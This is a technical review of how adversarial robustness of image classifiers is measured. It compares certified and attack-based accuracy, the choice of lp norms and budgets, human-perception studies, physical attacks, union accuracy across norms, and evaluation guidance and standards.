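Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack bound the same quantity only if the norm, budget and network all match. A table in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with accuracy certified at a numerically equal ℓ2 radius. Its caption correctly describes this as a consistency check, not a proof. The ℓ∞ ball is larger than the ℓ2 ball of the same radius, so the ℓ2 certificate gives no lower bound on accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack.

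For the best-known CIFAR-10 results, the norm and budget match but the networks don't:

| Budget | Certified accuracy | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.3% (Jiang and colleagues, ℓ∞ only) | 73.7% (RobustBench leader) |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 43% (Cohen and colleagues) | 85.0% (RobustBench leader) |

These gaps of around 40 points may arise partly because the RobustBench leaders are more robust than the certified networks, which have lower clean accuracy. Attacks may also overestimate the leaders' robust accuracy, and no certificate in the table limits by how much.

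The MNIST ablation classifier has a median certificate of 8 pixels, while a black-box attack on a sample of 275 images needed to change a median of 31 pixels. The attack may have missed smaller successful perturbations, particularly because the classifier's random selections make it hard to attack. The certificate may also be too cautious, since it is calculated as if every selection containing a changed pixel were classified the way the attacker wants.

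A smoothing certificate can be far below the true radius even with unlimited samples. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with σ = 1 and a base classifier that outputs −1 near zero and +1 everywhere else. If the −1 region runs from −0.613 to 0.613, then +1 gets 54% of the vote at zero and a larger share at every other point. The smoothed classifier therefore always outputs +1, but the formula certifies a radius of only 0.1. The formula uses only the vote at zero, and a different base classifier with the same vote there could produce a smoothed classifier that fails just beyond that radius.

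In ℓ0, a certificate can show which of two classifiers is more robust when attacks alone could not. The CIFAR-10 ablation classifier has a certified accuracy of at least 50% when an attacker may change any seven pixels. The accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained ResNet-18 fell to 45.2% under a variant of GRS that changed only five pixels. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, the ablation classifier is therefore more robust at seven pixels, and no future attack can reverse that order.

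Networks trained on sparse attacks may be even more robust. On CIFAR-100, the best network in Zhong and colleagues' experiments kept 55.3% accuracy under sAA limited to ten pixels. That accuracy is not certified, so a stronger attack could lower it by any amount.

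## Human perception, physical attacks and the choice of norm

Most evaluations leave out few-pixel attacks, and there is a reasonable argument for doing so. An adversarial example is supposed to look like the original picture, and one with scattered, brightly coloured pixels usually doesn't. *Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) criticises ℓ0 attacks in general because their large changes to single pixels are visible to the naked eye. If such changes would occur only in contrived attacks, a robustness test loses little by ignoring them.

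Software can also detect sparse perturbations. The statistical detector in *USAD* (2026) caught sparse-PGD perturbations of 10 to 100 pixels almost every time. But it mainly targets ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, so its success is no particular reason to exclude sparse ones from robustness tests. Sparse-PGD is also not designed to evade detectors, and Carlini and Wagner defeated many earlier detectors with attacks that were.

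### Whether the attacker has to hide

The argument assumes that attackers need to stay unnoticed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by what they may submit:

- a picture that nobody can distinguish from the original
- a visibly altered picture with the same content, such as a pirated boxing match cropped to get past a copyright filter
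- anything that looks unsuspicious, such as a disguised face that has to pass a guard
- anything that carries a payload, such as an advertisement in a spam email or a working piece of malware
- anything at all, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone

They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need the first kind and found no compelling example. Being hard to notice often helps an attacker, but it is rarely essential. For example, people who watch a pirated boxing match are on the attacker's side, so the attacker doesn't need to hide changes to the video from them.

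This answers the complaint about visibility, but it doesn't make pixel budgets realistic. Gilmer and colleagues criticize ℓ0 as much as the other norms. An attacker who doesn't need to hide usually has no reason to stop at 20 pixels. To illustrate this, they attacked an MNIST network that nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget. Changing only background pixels that weren't close to the digit reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the picture at a random angle fooled it after a median of six attempts, without access to its weights.

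They do accept one use of norm balls outside security. Researchers can score a classifier on new pictures without asking people to label each one, by giving a picture very close to a labelled one the same label. This only works if people would give both pictures the same label.

### What viewers notice

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured when a change first becomes noticeable. Participants saw a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a perturbation one brightness step at a time. They stopped when they first saw a difference, and they could go back to the original to compare. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed the attention checks. These are some of the median sizes at which they stopped:

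| Picture | What changed | Coordinates | Median change when noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red channel of random pixels | 288 | 62 steps |
| Cat | Red channel around the eyes | 288 | 37 steps |
| Panda | Red channel of random pixels | 288 | 57.5 steps |
| Panda | All channels of random pixels | 288 | 31 steps |
| Panda | All channels of a central square | 30,603 | 6 steps |
| Panda | Every coordinate | 268,203 | 9.5 steps |

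The two rows for the cat alone rule out every norm in this family. Equal changes to equal numbers of coordinates have the same size for every p, but people noticed the change around the eyes much sooner. The panda's last two rows also fit no norm, because the change to the whole picture should have become visible before the change to a part of it. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

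Of the measures tested, the ℓ3 norm varied least at the point where people noticed the change. This result gives the objection some support. On a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 8/255 in every coordinate has an ℓ3 norm of 0.46, while changing 20 pixels completely can give a norm as high as 3.9. The usual sparse attacks are therefore probably easier to see than the usual dense ones. However, the ℓ3 norm was only a rough fit, and the experiment used just three photographs, all much larger than CIFAR-10 images.

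However, very sparse changes can be hard to see. Many participants never noticed a change to one colour channel of one pixel, even at 128 intensity steps, sixteen times the standard CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ budget.

Dense changes aren't reliably invisible either. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people looking for altered pictures flagged 42% of those attacked at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and 27.4% of those attacked at 8/255. A second test compared four attack methods at 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 attacked images, believed that half were clean, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% from each of the two least visible ones, so visibility depended heavily on the attack even at the same budget. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*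 (2025), which surveyed 330 people, used a change of 8/255 as its example of a highly perturbed image.

People can also miss changes that are too large for any small norm budget. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), 598 online workers compared original photographs with versions whose colours or textures an attack had altered. Each pair appeared for three seconds. The workers chose the recoloured picture as the realistic one 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

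*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) collected people's ratings of adversarial images and also concluded that the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms don't correlate with human judgment. Learned distances may do better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compared several kinds of attack and found that LPIPS closely tracked what viewers noticed. The choice of network features seems to matter, since Sen and colleagues found that distances in the last hidden layer of an image classifier matched human judgment poorly.

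### When a small change alters the right answer

A viewer may notice a change and still recognise the object. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) asked 399 people to label 25 images each. One group saw originals, a second saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount to fool people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels.

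| Size of change | Images | Originals | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, under 5% of pixels on average | MNIST | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2, 6 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞, 0.1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the 3% result, a member of the team redrew digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. The same pixel budget allows both changes that barely affect people and changes that turn one digit into another. The two CIFAR-10 results are less relevant to current benchmarks, because the ℓ2 budget is twelve times the usual size and the ℓ∞ budget is more than three times the usual size.

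In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether images attacked within the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 still fit their original labels. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the team's own network, the current RobustBench leader. An image counted as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

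If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be about 90%. In that case, a perfect score on this benchmark is neither achievable nor desirable. With the 727 images removed, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. All three people belonged to the research team, so the exact figures need checking in a larger study. Still, their accuracy was 25 points lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions of the same images. The usual assumption that no change within 8/255 alters the true class is evidently wrong for some images.

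If a norm ball around an image contains images that people would label differently, robustness throughout the ball is a fault. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people give image x a different label. A classifier that is robust at some ε above ε*(x) must give the original label to an image that people label differently. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A classifier certified to label that image a 3 under any change of up to 25 pixels would also have to label the 5 a 3.

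They call such inputs invariance adversarial examples, because the classifier's answer stays the same when it should change. Their attack on MNIST uses no classifier at all:

1. Take a test digit and search the training set for digits of other classes.
2. Rotate and shift these slightly, and keep the one closest to the test digit under the chosen norm.
3. Change the test digit towards it within the ℓ∞ budget. For ℓ0, group the differing pixels into clusters and apply only some of the clusters, so that the change stays small.
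4. Ask people what the result shows.

Forty people labelled the images, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on the same new digit. The ℓ0 attack changed a median of 25 pixels and succeeded in 55 of 100 cases. The ℓ∞ attack succeeded in 21% of cases at a budget of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, and in 37% at 0.4. Editing the digits by hand at a budget of 0.4 succeeded in 88% of cases.

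Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often networks agreed with people on images whose label had changed (here by a simple plurality of the people's answers):

| MNIST network | ℓ0 examples | ℓ∞ examples, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 51% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 0.3 | 56% | 16% |
| Trained against ℓ2 attacks at 2 | 27% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence that models each digit class | 47% | 8% |

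The undefended network did best because it changed its answer when the digit changed. Some of these examples exceed the budget a defence was built for, but the pattern also appeared among networks that differed only in training budget. Those trained with larger ℓ∞ budgets agreed with people less often, and agreement was already falling at budgets below 0.1.

A certificate offers no protection when a perturbation changes the label people would give, because it only guarantees that the model keeps the original label. One MNIST defence has a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. On the 100 automatically produced examples at that budget, its output matched the original test label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 examples made by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

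It would be hard to solve the problem by finding a better norm. If a distance always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, anyone could use it to classify a new picture perfectly by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. Constructing such a distance is therefore as hard as the classification task itself.

How much this matters depends on the budget and the images. MNIST digits consist of a few strokes, and the budgets used on them are large. In photographs, the gap between the budget and the change needed to replace an object can be wider. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, more than six times the ℓ2 budget of 3 that Scionis and colleagues used on ImageNet. But subtler changes can also mislead people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*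 (2023) used robust networks to find perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 30 that strongly changed the category people reported, although random perturbations of that size had little effect.

For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the leading network still misclassifies far more images than the 7% of the test set that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, so most of its errors leave real room for improvement. For ℓ0, the MNIST results are a reason to ask people about the altered images before crediting a network for withstanding a larger k.

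### Norms between ℓ1 and ℓ2

An intermediate norm might suit an attacker better if neither very sparse nor very dense changes are ideal. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang varied p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05 in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026). They attacked nine architectures on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. They chose the budget for each combination of network, dataset and p that reduced accuracy to a third of its clean value, so that the attacks were equally effective and only the shape of the perturbations differed.

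They measured sparsity in two ways. One was the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of wealth. The other was the Hoyer measure,

$$\frac{\sqrt N - \|\delta\|_1/\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt N - 1},$$

which is 1 if only one of N coordinates changes and 0 if all change equally. It uses the same ratio of norms as the effective support in Shirian and colleagues' experiments. On a CIFAR-10 image, an effective support of 37 coordinates gives 0.91 and one of 90 gives 0.84. For smoothness, they measured how little a perturbation changes under blurring or under a filter that removes fine detail, and how well each pixel's neighbours predict it.

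They rescaled all five measures to run from 0 to 1, then chose the p at which the lowest measure was highest. The best values were around 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly between 1.4 and 1.5 for transformers. Sparsity peaked at around 1.3 instead of at 1, which is surprising because ℓ1 is the norm people associate with sparse solutions.

The attack algorithm explains part of that surprise. Duhme and colleagues used ℓ1-APGD at p = 1 and a different method at every other p, and for most networks the second method gave sparser perturbations at p = 1.01 than ℓ1-APGD did at p = 1. The selection rule also favours intermediate values of p. It picks the p whose lowest score is highest, and when sparsity generally falls with p and smoothness generally rises, that p will usually be somewhere in the middle.

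More importantly, they measured only the perturbations and did not have people judge whether one with p = 1.4 is harder to see. Their range of norms also excluded ℓ3, which best fitted Sen and colleagues' viewers. Their result is a reason to try intermediate norms in a study with people, but not yet a reason to add p = 1.4 to a benchmark.

### A case where the attacker does have to hide

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds faint marks to the empty bubble beside a candidate's name, in the hope that a classifier will read it as filled. Voters see the ballot, so the marks have to go unnoticed.

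Six election security experts looked at printed examples and chose, by majority vote, the largest budget that seemed imperceptible for each attack. They accepted 16/255 for ℓ∞, 20 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ2, but only a single changed pixel for ℓ0. (The next larger ℓ0 budget on offer was 10 pixels.) Kamal's team then printed and scanned the attacked bubbles, 144,000 in all over every budget. Each cell gives accuracy before and after printing, at the budgets the experts chose:

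| Classifier | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (SVM) | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 60.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% | 100% → 100% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% → 100% | 50.0% → 70.8% | 0.0% → 94.6% | 88.9% → 100% |
| ResNet-20 | 0.0% → 100% | 0.0% → 97.1% | 0.0% → 98.9% | 99.8% → 100% |
| CaiT, a transformer | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.9% → 50.1% | 49.8% → 50.3% | 100% → 100% |

Printing made some attacks harmless and hardly affected others. Kamal and colleagues found that ℓ1 was the most effective attack after printing for three of the four classifiers, but its advantage was large only on VGG-16. It led ℓ2 by 0.2 points on CaiT and by less than two points on ResNet-20, where no attack had much effect.

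Once printed, the one-pixel attack failed on all four classifiers, so the objection to sparse attacks holds here. This was a laboratory demonstration, and none of the classifiers is used in elections.

### Where a count of changes is the natural limit

In some applications, the number of changes describes what can go wrong better than their size does. Stickers are the usual example, because a sticker can have any colours but covers only part of an object. Evtimov and colleagues fooled a classifier with stickers on physical stop signs, and Gilmer and colleagues remark that this change is small only in ℓ0. The attack was a research demonstration, and the threat seen on real roads is cruder. People and storms knock signs over, and someone can cover a sign with a bag without knowing any machine learning.

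ℓ0 describes stickers only roughly, because their pixels lie next to each other and have to survive changes in light and viewing angle. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) lists stickers, fake eyeglasses and 3D-printed objects among the attacks that are difficult even to specify mathematically. The usual pixel budgets are also too small for them. A sticker that covers 5% of an ImageNet picture changes about 2,500 pixels, 25 times the largest budget in the GRS experiments.

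The ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels, fits faulty camera pixels more closely. A dead pixel gives the same value whatever the scene, so the size of the error varies with the picture while the number of dead pixels stays fixed. Gilmer and colleagues cite work by Globerson and Roweis on classifiers that must handle deleted pixels, including worst-case guarantees. But camera faults aren't chosen to do the most damage, so the relevant measure is accuracy with randomly chosen faults, for which accuracy under an ℓ0 attack is a pessimistic estimate.

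Spammers deliberately misspell words that filters associate with spam, and Sculley and colleagues designed a filter to withstand this. Each misspelling makes the message a little harder to read, so it makes sense to assume that a spammer will alter only a limited number of words. Gilmer and colleagues single out an earlier study of spam for giving a realistic reason to use an ℓ0 budget, which caps the number of changes.

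A small ℓ0 budget in a detector's features is a poor model of what malware authors do. Many detectors turn a program into a list of features, and at least two defences assume that an attacker would change only a few of them. But malware authors already use encrypted payloads and randomised decryption routines, which can alter a great many features while the program still works.

The same test applies to tabular records such as loan applications. Limiting the number of altered fields makes sense if an applicant can falsify only a few fields but can write anything in them. It works poorly if some fields are much easier to falsify than others, or if one lie changes several fields at once.

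### Matching the norm to the application

The objection to few-pixel attacks is sound when someone will look at the picture and can act on what they see. When a system processes images without anyone looking, visibility gives no reason to leave them out. The cases above suggest the following tests:

| Application | What limits the change | Tests that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots and other inspected images | What people notice | ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, with budgets chosen by viewers and results measured after printing |
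| Signs and objects in public places | The area an attacker can cover | Patches of realistic size, with ℓ0 in pixels as a rough substitute |
| Cameras with failing pixels | The number of faults | Random pixel faults, with ℓ0 attacks as the worst case |
| Forms and other records | The number of fields someone can falsify | ℓ0 counted in fields, if the fields are about equally hard to falsify |
| Spam, malware and pirated video | The payload has to keep working | The evasions that attackers already use, with a norm only where it describes them |

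A general-purpose image classifier may be used in several of these settings, and its developers often can't know which. They therefore have reason to test it under ℓ1, ℓ0 and at least one dense norm, and also against patches and colour changes.

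## What a robustness report should state

The way a report combines scores from several norms can determine which of two models looks more robust. The AutoAttack results of Scionis and colleagues show this for two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained by Cui and colleagues against ℓ∞ attacks and the other by Jiang and colleagues against ℓ1 attacks.

| Network | ℓ1, 12 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Average | Highest possible union accuracy |
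|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 10.3% | 70.9% | 67.8% | 49.7% | 10.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% | 49.9% | 35.5% |

The averages are almost equal, but the limits on union accuracy are 25 points apart. Which figure matters depends on the attacker. If an attacker picks one of the three norms at random for each image, the expected accuracy is the average. An attacker who uses the same norm on every image can reduce accuracy to the lowest of the three scores. An attacker who tries all three norms on every image reduces it to the union accuracy. A white-box attacker can do this, so the average overstates the robustness of both networks, especially Cui and colleagues' network.

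The average also depends heavily on which norms are included. Over ℓ2 and ℓ∞, the two norms on RobustBench, Cui and colleagues' network averages about 69%, compared with 49% for the other network. Over ℓ1 and ℓ∞, it averages 39%, compared with 44%. Adding a norm can raise or lower the average, but it can never raise union accuracy.

### Why union accuracy needs a result for every image

The true union accuracies may be lower than these limits. Jiang and colleagues' network correctly classified 355 of 1,000 test images under ℓ∞ attacks. If it also classified all 355 correctly under the other attacks, its union accuracy is 35.5%. But it misclassified 480 images under ℓ1 attacks and 378 under ℓ2 attacks, and those could include all 355. Its union accuracy would then be zero, below the 10.3% that Cui and colleagues' network might have.

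Such a reversal is very unlikely. In Croce and Hein's single-norm training experiment, union accuracy equalled the lowest score for two of the three networks and was about four points below it for the third. The lowest score is therefore a decent estimate of union accuracy, but it can be several points too high.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend counting by image when a tester runs several attacks. Let c(a, x) be 1 if the network classifies image x correctly under attack a, and 0 otherwise. Then

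$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\min_a c(a,x)\;\le\;\min_a\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}c(a,x).$$

The left side takes the worst attack for each image, then averages over the test set D. The right side is the score under the single most effective attack. Carlini and colleagues meant the formula for attacks within one threat model, but it also works when the attacks a use different norms, in which case the left side is union accuracy.

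A tester who uses minimum-norm attacks can publish something more useful than a yes or no for each image, namely the smallest successful perturbation found in each norm. If d₁(x), d₂(x) and d∞(x) are these sizes, union accuracy at any three budgets is

$$U(\epsilon_1,\epsilon_2,\epsilon_\infty)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb 1\,[\,d_1(x)>\epsilon_1,\ d_2(x)>\epsilon_2,\ d_\infty(x)>\epsilon_\infty\,].$$

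Take four invented images:

| Image | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.9 | 10/255 |
| 2 | 14 | 0.7 | 5/255 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.8 | 12/255 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.3 | 4/255 |

At the usual budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, only image 1 survives the attacks in all three norms, so union accuracy is 25%. A reader who considers an ℓ1 budget of 12 too large can lower it to 5 without running another attack. Image 3 then survives as well, and union accuracy is 50%.

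This only works if every norm is tested on the same images. Scionis and colleagues used a fixed set of 1,000 images for each combination of network and norm, but they do not state that the sets match. If the sets differ, even the limits in the first table are estimates. Sampling error is about two percentage points for a score of 10.3% and three for 35.5%, so the gap between the two networks holds even if the sets differ.

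### What published guidance asks for

Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidance because most defences had failed soon after publication, usually because the original tests were too weak. They first call for a precise threat model that states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. The claim "67.8% of these images withstand every change within 8/255" is testable because one more adversarial example would disprove it, whereas "robust to small changes" is not testable.

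They also ask researchers to justify the norm and budget instead of copying them. For a task whose inputs are yes-or-no features, for example, they suggest that ℓ0 may deserve more attention than ℓ∞. Their other requests concern the quality of the test:

- Design attacks for the particular defence, and include at least one that uses no gradients.
- Double the number of attack iterations and check that the success rate stays the same.
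- Report clean accuracy, and for a model that can refuse to answer, how accuracy changes with the refusal threshold.
- Plot accuracy against the budget until it reaches zero.
- List every attack with its settings, and release the code and the trained model.

The curve describes the model and also helps check the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If measured accuracy at that budget is still well above chance, the attack has failed. Releasing the model saves later testers from rebuilding it. When some of the same researchers re-tested a group of defences in 2018, rebuilding them took five times as long as attacking them.

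*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) applies the checklist to a defence called Sabre. In Sabre's original evaluation, robust accuracy was higher under 100 steps of PGD than under a single-step attack, which should never happen, because more steps give an attacker more chances. The evaluation also included no adaptive or gradient-free attack. It reported 30% robust accuracy for ordinary PGD training at a budget of 0.3, when the true figure was above 90%, which made Sabre look better by comparison. Correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

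But an evaluation can follow this guidance closely and still cover only one norm. Carlini and colleagues ask for wider tests of defences presented as generally robust, and suggest rotations, shifts, common corruptions and random noise. They name attacks to start with for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, but none for ℓ0, and their ℓ1 suggestion, the elastic-net attack, predates ℓ1-APGD. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a recent example of an evaluation limited to one norm, cites the checklist as the reason for using AutoAttack, then runs it on 1,024 images at several budgets, all in ℓ∞. That may be enough for a paper mainly about privacy, but it leaves sparse changes untested.

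The guidance also limits what a result in another norm can prove. If a paper claims that a defence is robust to ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with a small ℓ∞ norm but an ℓ2 norm above 1.5 does not refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues still call such a result important, because it shows where the defence may be of little use. By this rule, a score of 10.3% under ℓ1 does not refute Cui and colleagues' ℓ∞ result, but it is evidence against calling the network "robust" without naming the norm.

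*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% at 4/255 doesn't show how small a perturbation is enough to make the other 10% of images fail. They might fail only at 3/255, or they might fail at a hundredth of that. The paper treats a failure at a smaller perturbation as more severe. It proposes that an auditor add chosen examples to the training data and look for cases in which the finished model is weaker than its average suggests. A robustness curve partly shows how severe the failures are, since a steep drop near zero means that many images fail under tiny changes. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, a documentation page for a library of robustness tests, likewise recommends plotting performance against attack effort, which can be the size of the perturbation or the number of queries.

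### Which norms researchers use

Surveys consistently describe dense norms as dominant but give few counts. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) lists ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as the most common norms, and Duhme and colleagues add ℓ1. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023) reproduces a table that sorts about 35 papers from 2014 to 2020 by norm. These papers are not a systematic sample, so the table cannot show what share of research covers each norm.

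The preference has more to do with convenience than with attackers. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) calls the reasons "mainly technical". Most attacks follow a gradient, and the ℓ0 count has no useful one. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), ℓ∞ is popular in formal verification because it matches the budget of the fast gradient sign method, an early attack that moves every coordinate by the same amount.

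Researchers have developed better attacks for the norms they use often. When Scionis and colleagues raised their budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries per image, their attack optimality index rose by 1.12 percentage points in ℓ1 but only 0.28 in ℓ∞. They suggest that attacks in ℓ∞ are close to their limit because so much work has gone into them. A tester who gives every norm the same computing budget will therefore tend to overestimate robustness most in the less studied norms.

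### Standards and law

Official documents are much less specific than the research guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) wrote AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, to standardise terms and describe attacks and defences. In the chapter on attacks against finished models, NIST mentions ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ when describing particular methods. The chapter includes a call for testing defences with strong adaptive attacks and refers readers to published guidelines, but it does not prescribe a norm, a perturbation budget or a test procedure.

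A report that calls an attack "sparse" should state the unit, such as pixels or frames. For video classifiers, NIST uses the word for attacks that alter a small number of frames. Such an attack may change every pixel in those frames, which would be a dense perturbation in an image test.

The ISO/IEC 24029 standards series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview, and Part 2 (2023) sets out a methodology for using formal methods, which include exact verification.

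In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the threats that providers must address where appropriate, and it requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article sets no norm, budget or minimum score, so a provider can't tell from it whether 67.8% under ℓ∞ is enough or whether 10.3% under ℓ1 is a problem. A report that names its norm and justifies its budget at least gives a regulator a specific claim to assess.

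### One norm or several

The best argument for using a single norm is that it makes results comparable. Croce and colleagues fix the norm and budget of each RobustBench leaderboard, so anyone can compare a model from 2018 with one from 2024. A fixed norm also gives developers of training methods a clear target. Croce and colleagues add that progress on this target has been useful outside security, for example in transfer learning, where a network trained for one task is the starting point for another.

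Added computation is a weaker reason to omit a norm than it seems. AutoAttack skips images it has already broken, so a test takes the fewest queries in the norms where a model is weakest. For Cui and colleagues' network, the ℓ∞ test took an average of 6,687 queries per image and the ℓ1 test took 1,230. Adding ℓ1 to the ℓ∞ evaluation would have required about 18% more queries and exposed the network's largest known weakness in the three norms. A network that withstands the extra attacks takes more queries to test. For Jiang and colleagues' network, adding ℓ∞ to the ℓ1 test increases the number of queries by 69%.

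The case for several norms rests on coverage. Kotyan and Vargas (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Assessment*, argued early on that testers need both ℓ0 and ℓ∞. They attacked a ResNet and a CapsNet, a network that groups its units into "capsules", on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They used two search algorithms that need no gradients. The table gives the higher success rate of the two:

| Network | Ten pixels, any colours | Every coordinate, up to ten brightness steps |
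|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 85% | 83% |
| CapsNet | 57% | 97% |

The CapsNet looks much more robust than the ResNet in the first column and less robust in the second. The sample is small, and the attacks were not strong by current standards. One of the two attacks had a success rate of only 23% where the other reached 97%, which is a good reason for a report to name the attacks it used.

Kotyan and Vargas would leave out ℓ1 and ℓ2, but their argument for this is less convincing. They show a picture that becomes unrecognisable after a change with an ℓ2 norm of 356 on the 0-to-255 scale, and compare this with a maximum of 765 for a single pixel. That maximum is for ℓ1, and the ℓ2 maximum is about 442, which is still above 356. But 356 is 1.4 on the 0-to-1 scale, nearly three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so the example is a reason to choose small ℓ2 budgets and does not show that the norm is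 useless.

ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets are hard to compare across image sizes, but a harder problem is that no two norms share a scale. A small enough ℓ1 budget adds nothing to an ℓ∞ test, and a large enough one makes the ℓ∞ test redundant. Between those extremes, the choice of ℓ1 budget determines how much ℓ1 robustness affects union accuracy. Union accuracies are therefore comparable only when they use the same norms at the same budgets.

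Carlini and colleagues consider it meaningless to compare an ℓ∞-robust defence with an ℓ0-robust one, which is true if each has been scored only in its own norm. If both are tested against the same list of norms and budgets, that list is a common threat model and the comparison is sound. The list may still be a poor match for a particular application, so the report should give the score for each norm alongside the union score.

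Testing more norms also doesn't cover everything attackers do. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing websites that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by solving an optimisation problem. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model which fails under norm-bounded attacks will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. This is a fair reason to run norm tests, but "almost certainly" is too strong, because printing made the ℓ∞ attacks on VGG-16 harmless in the ballot experiment by Kamal and colleagues.

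One norm is still enough for a paper that compares two ways of training against ℓ∞ attacks, provided that its claim mentions ℓ∞.

### A report on one network

The results for Cui and colleagues' network are detailed enough to show what a report could look like. The table sets its AutoAttack scores beside those from the minimum-norm combinations at each query budget:

| Norm and budget | AutoAttack | 4,000 queries | 8,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
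|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 12 | 10.3% | 10.8% | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 70.9% | 70.2% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 67.8% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ scores hardly change between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, so these attacks have probably found nearly all the adversarial examples they can. The ℓ1 score drops at each step and might drop further with a larger budget, so the ℓ1 evaluation is unfinished by the doubling test in the 2019 checklist. The ℓ1 score also sets the upper limit on union accuracy, which is now 9.5%.

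The three AutoAttack runs took about 14,900 queries per image in total. The minimum-norm attacks took up to 12,000 queries per image in each of four norms, or up to 48,000 in total, but they produced full curves of robust accuracy against perturbation size.

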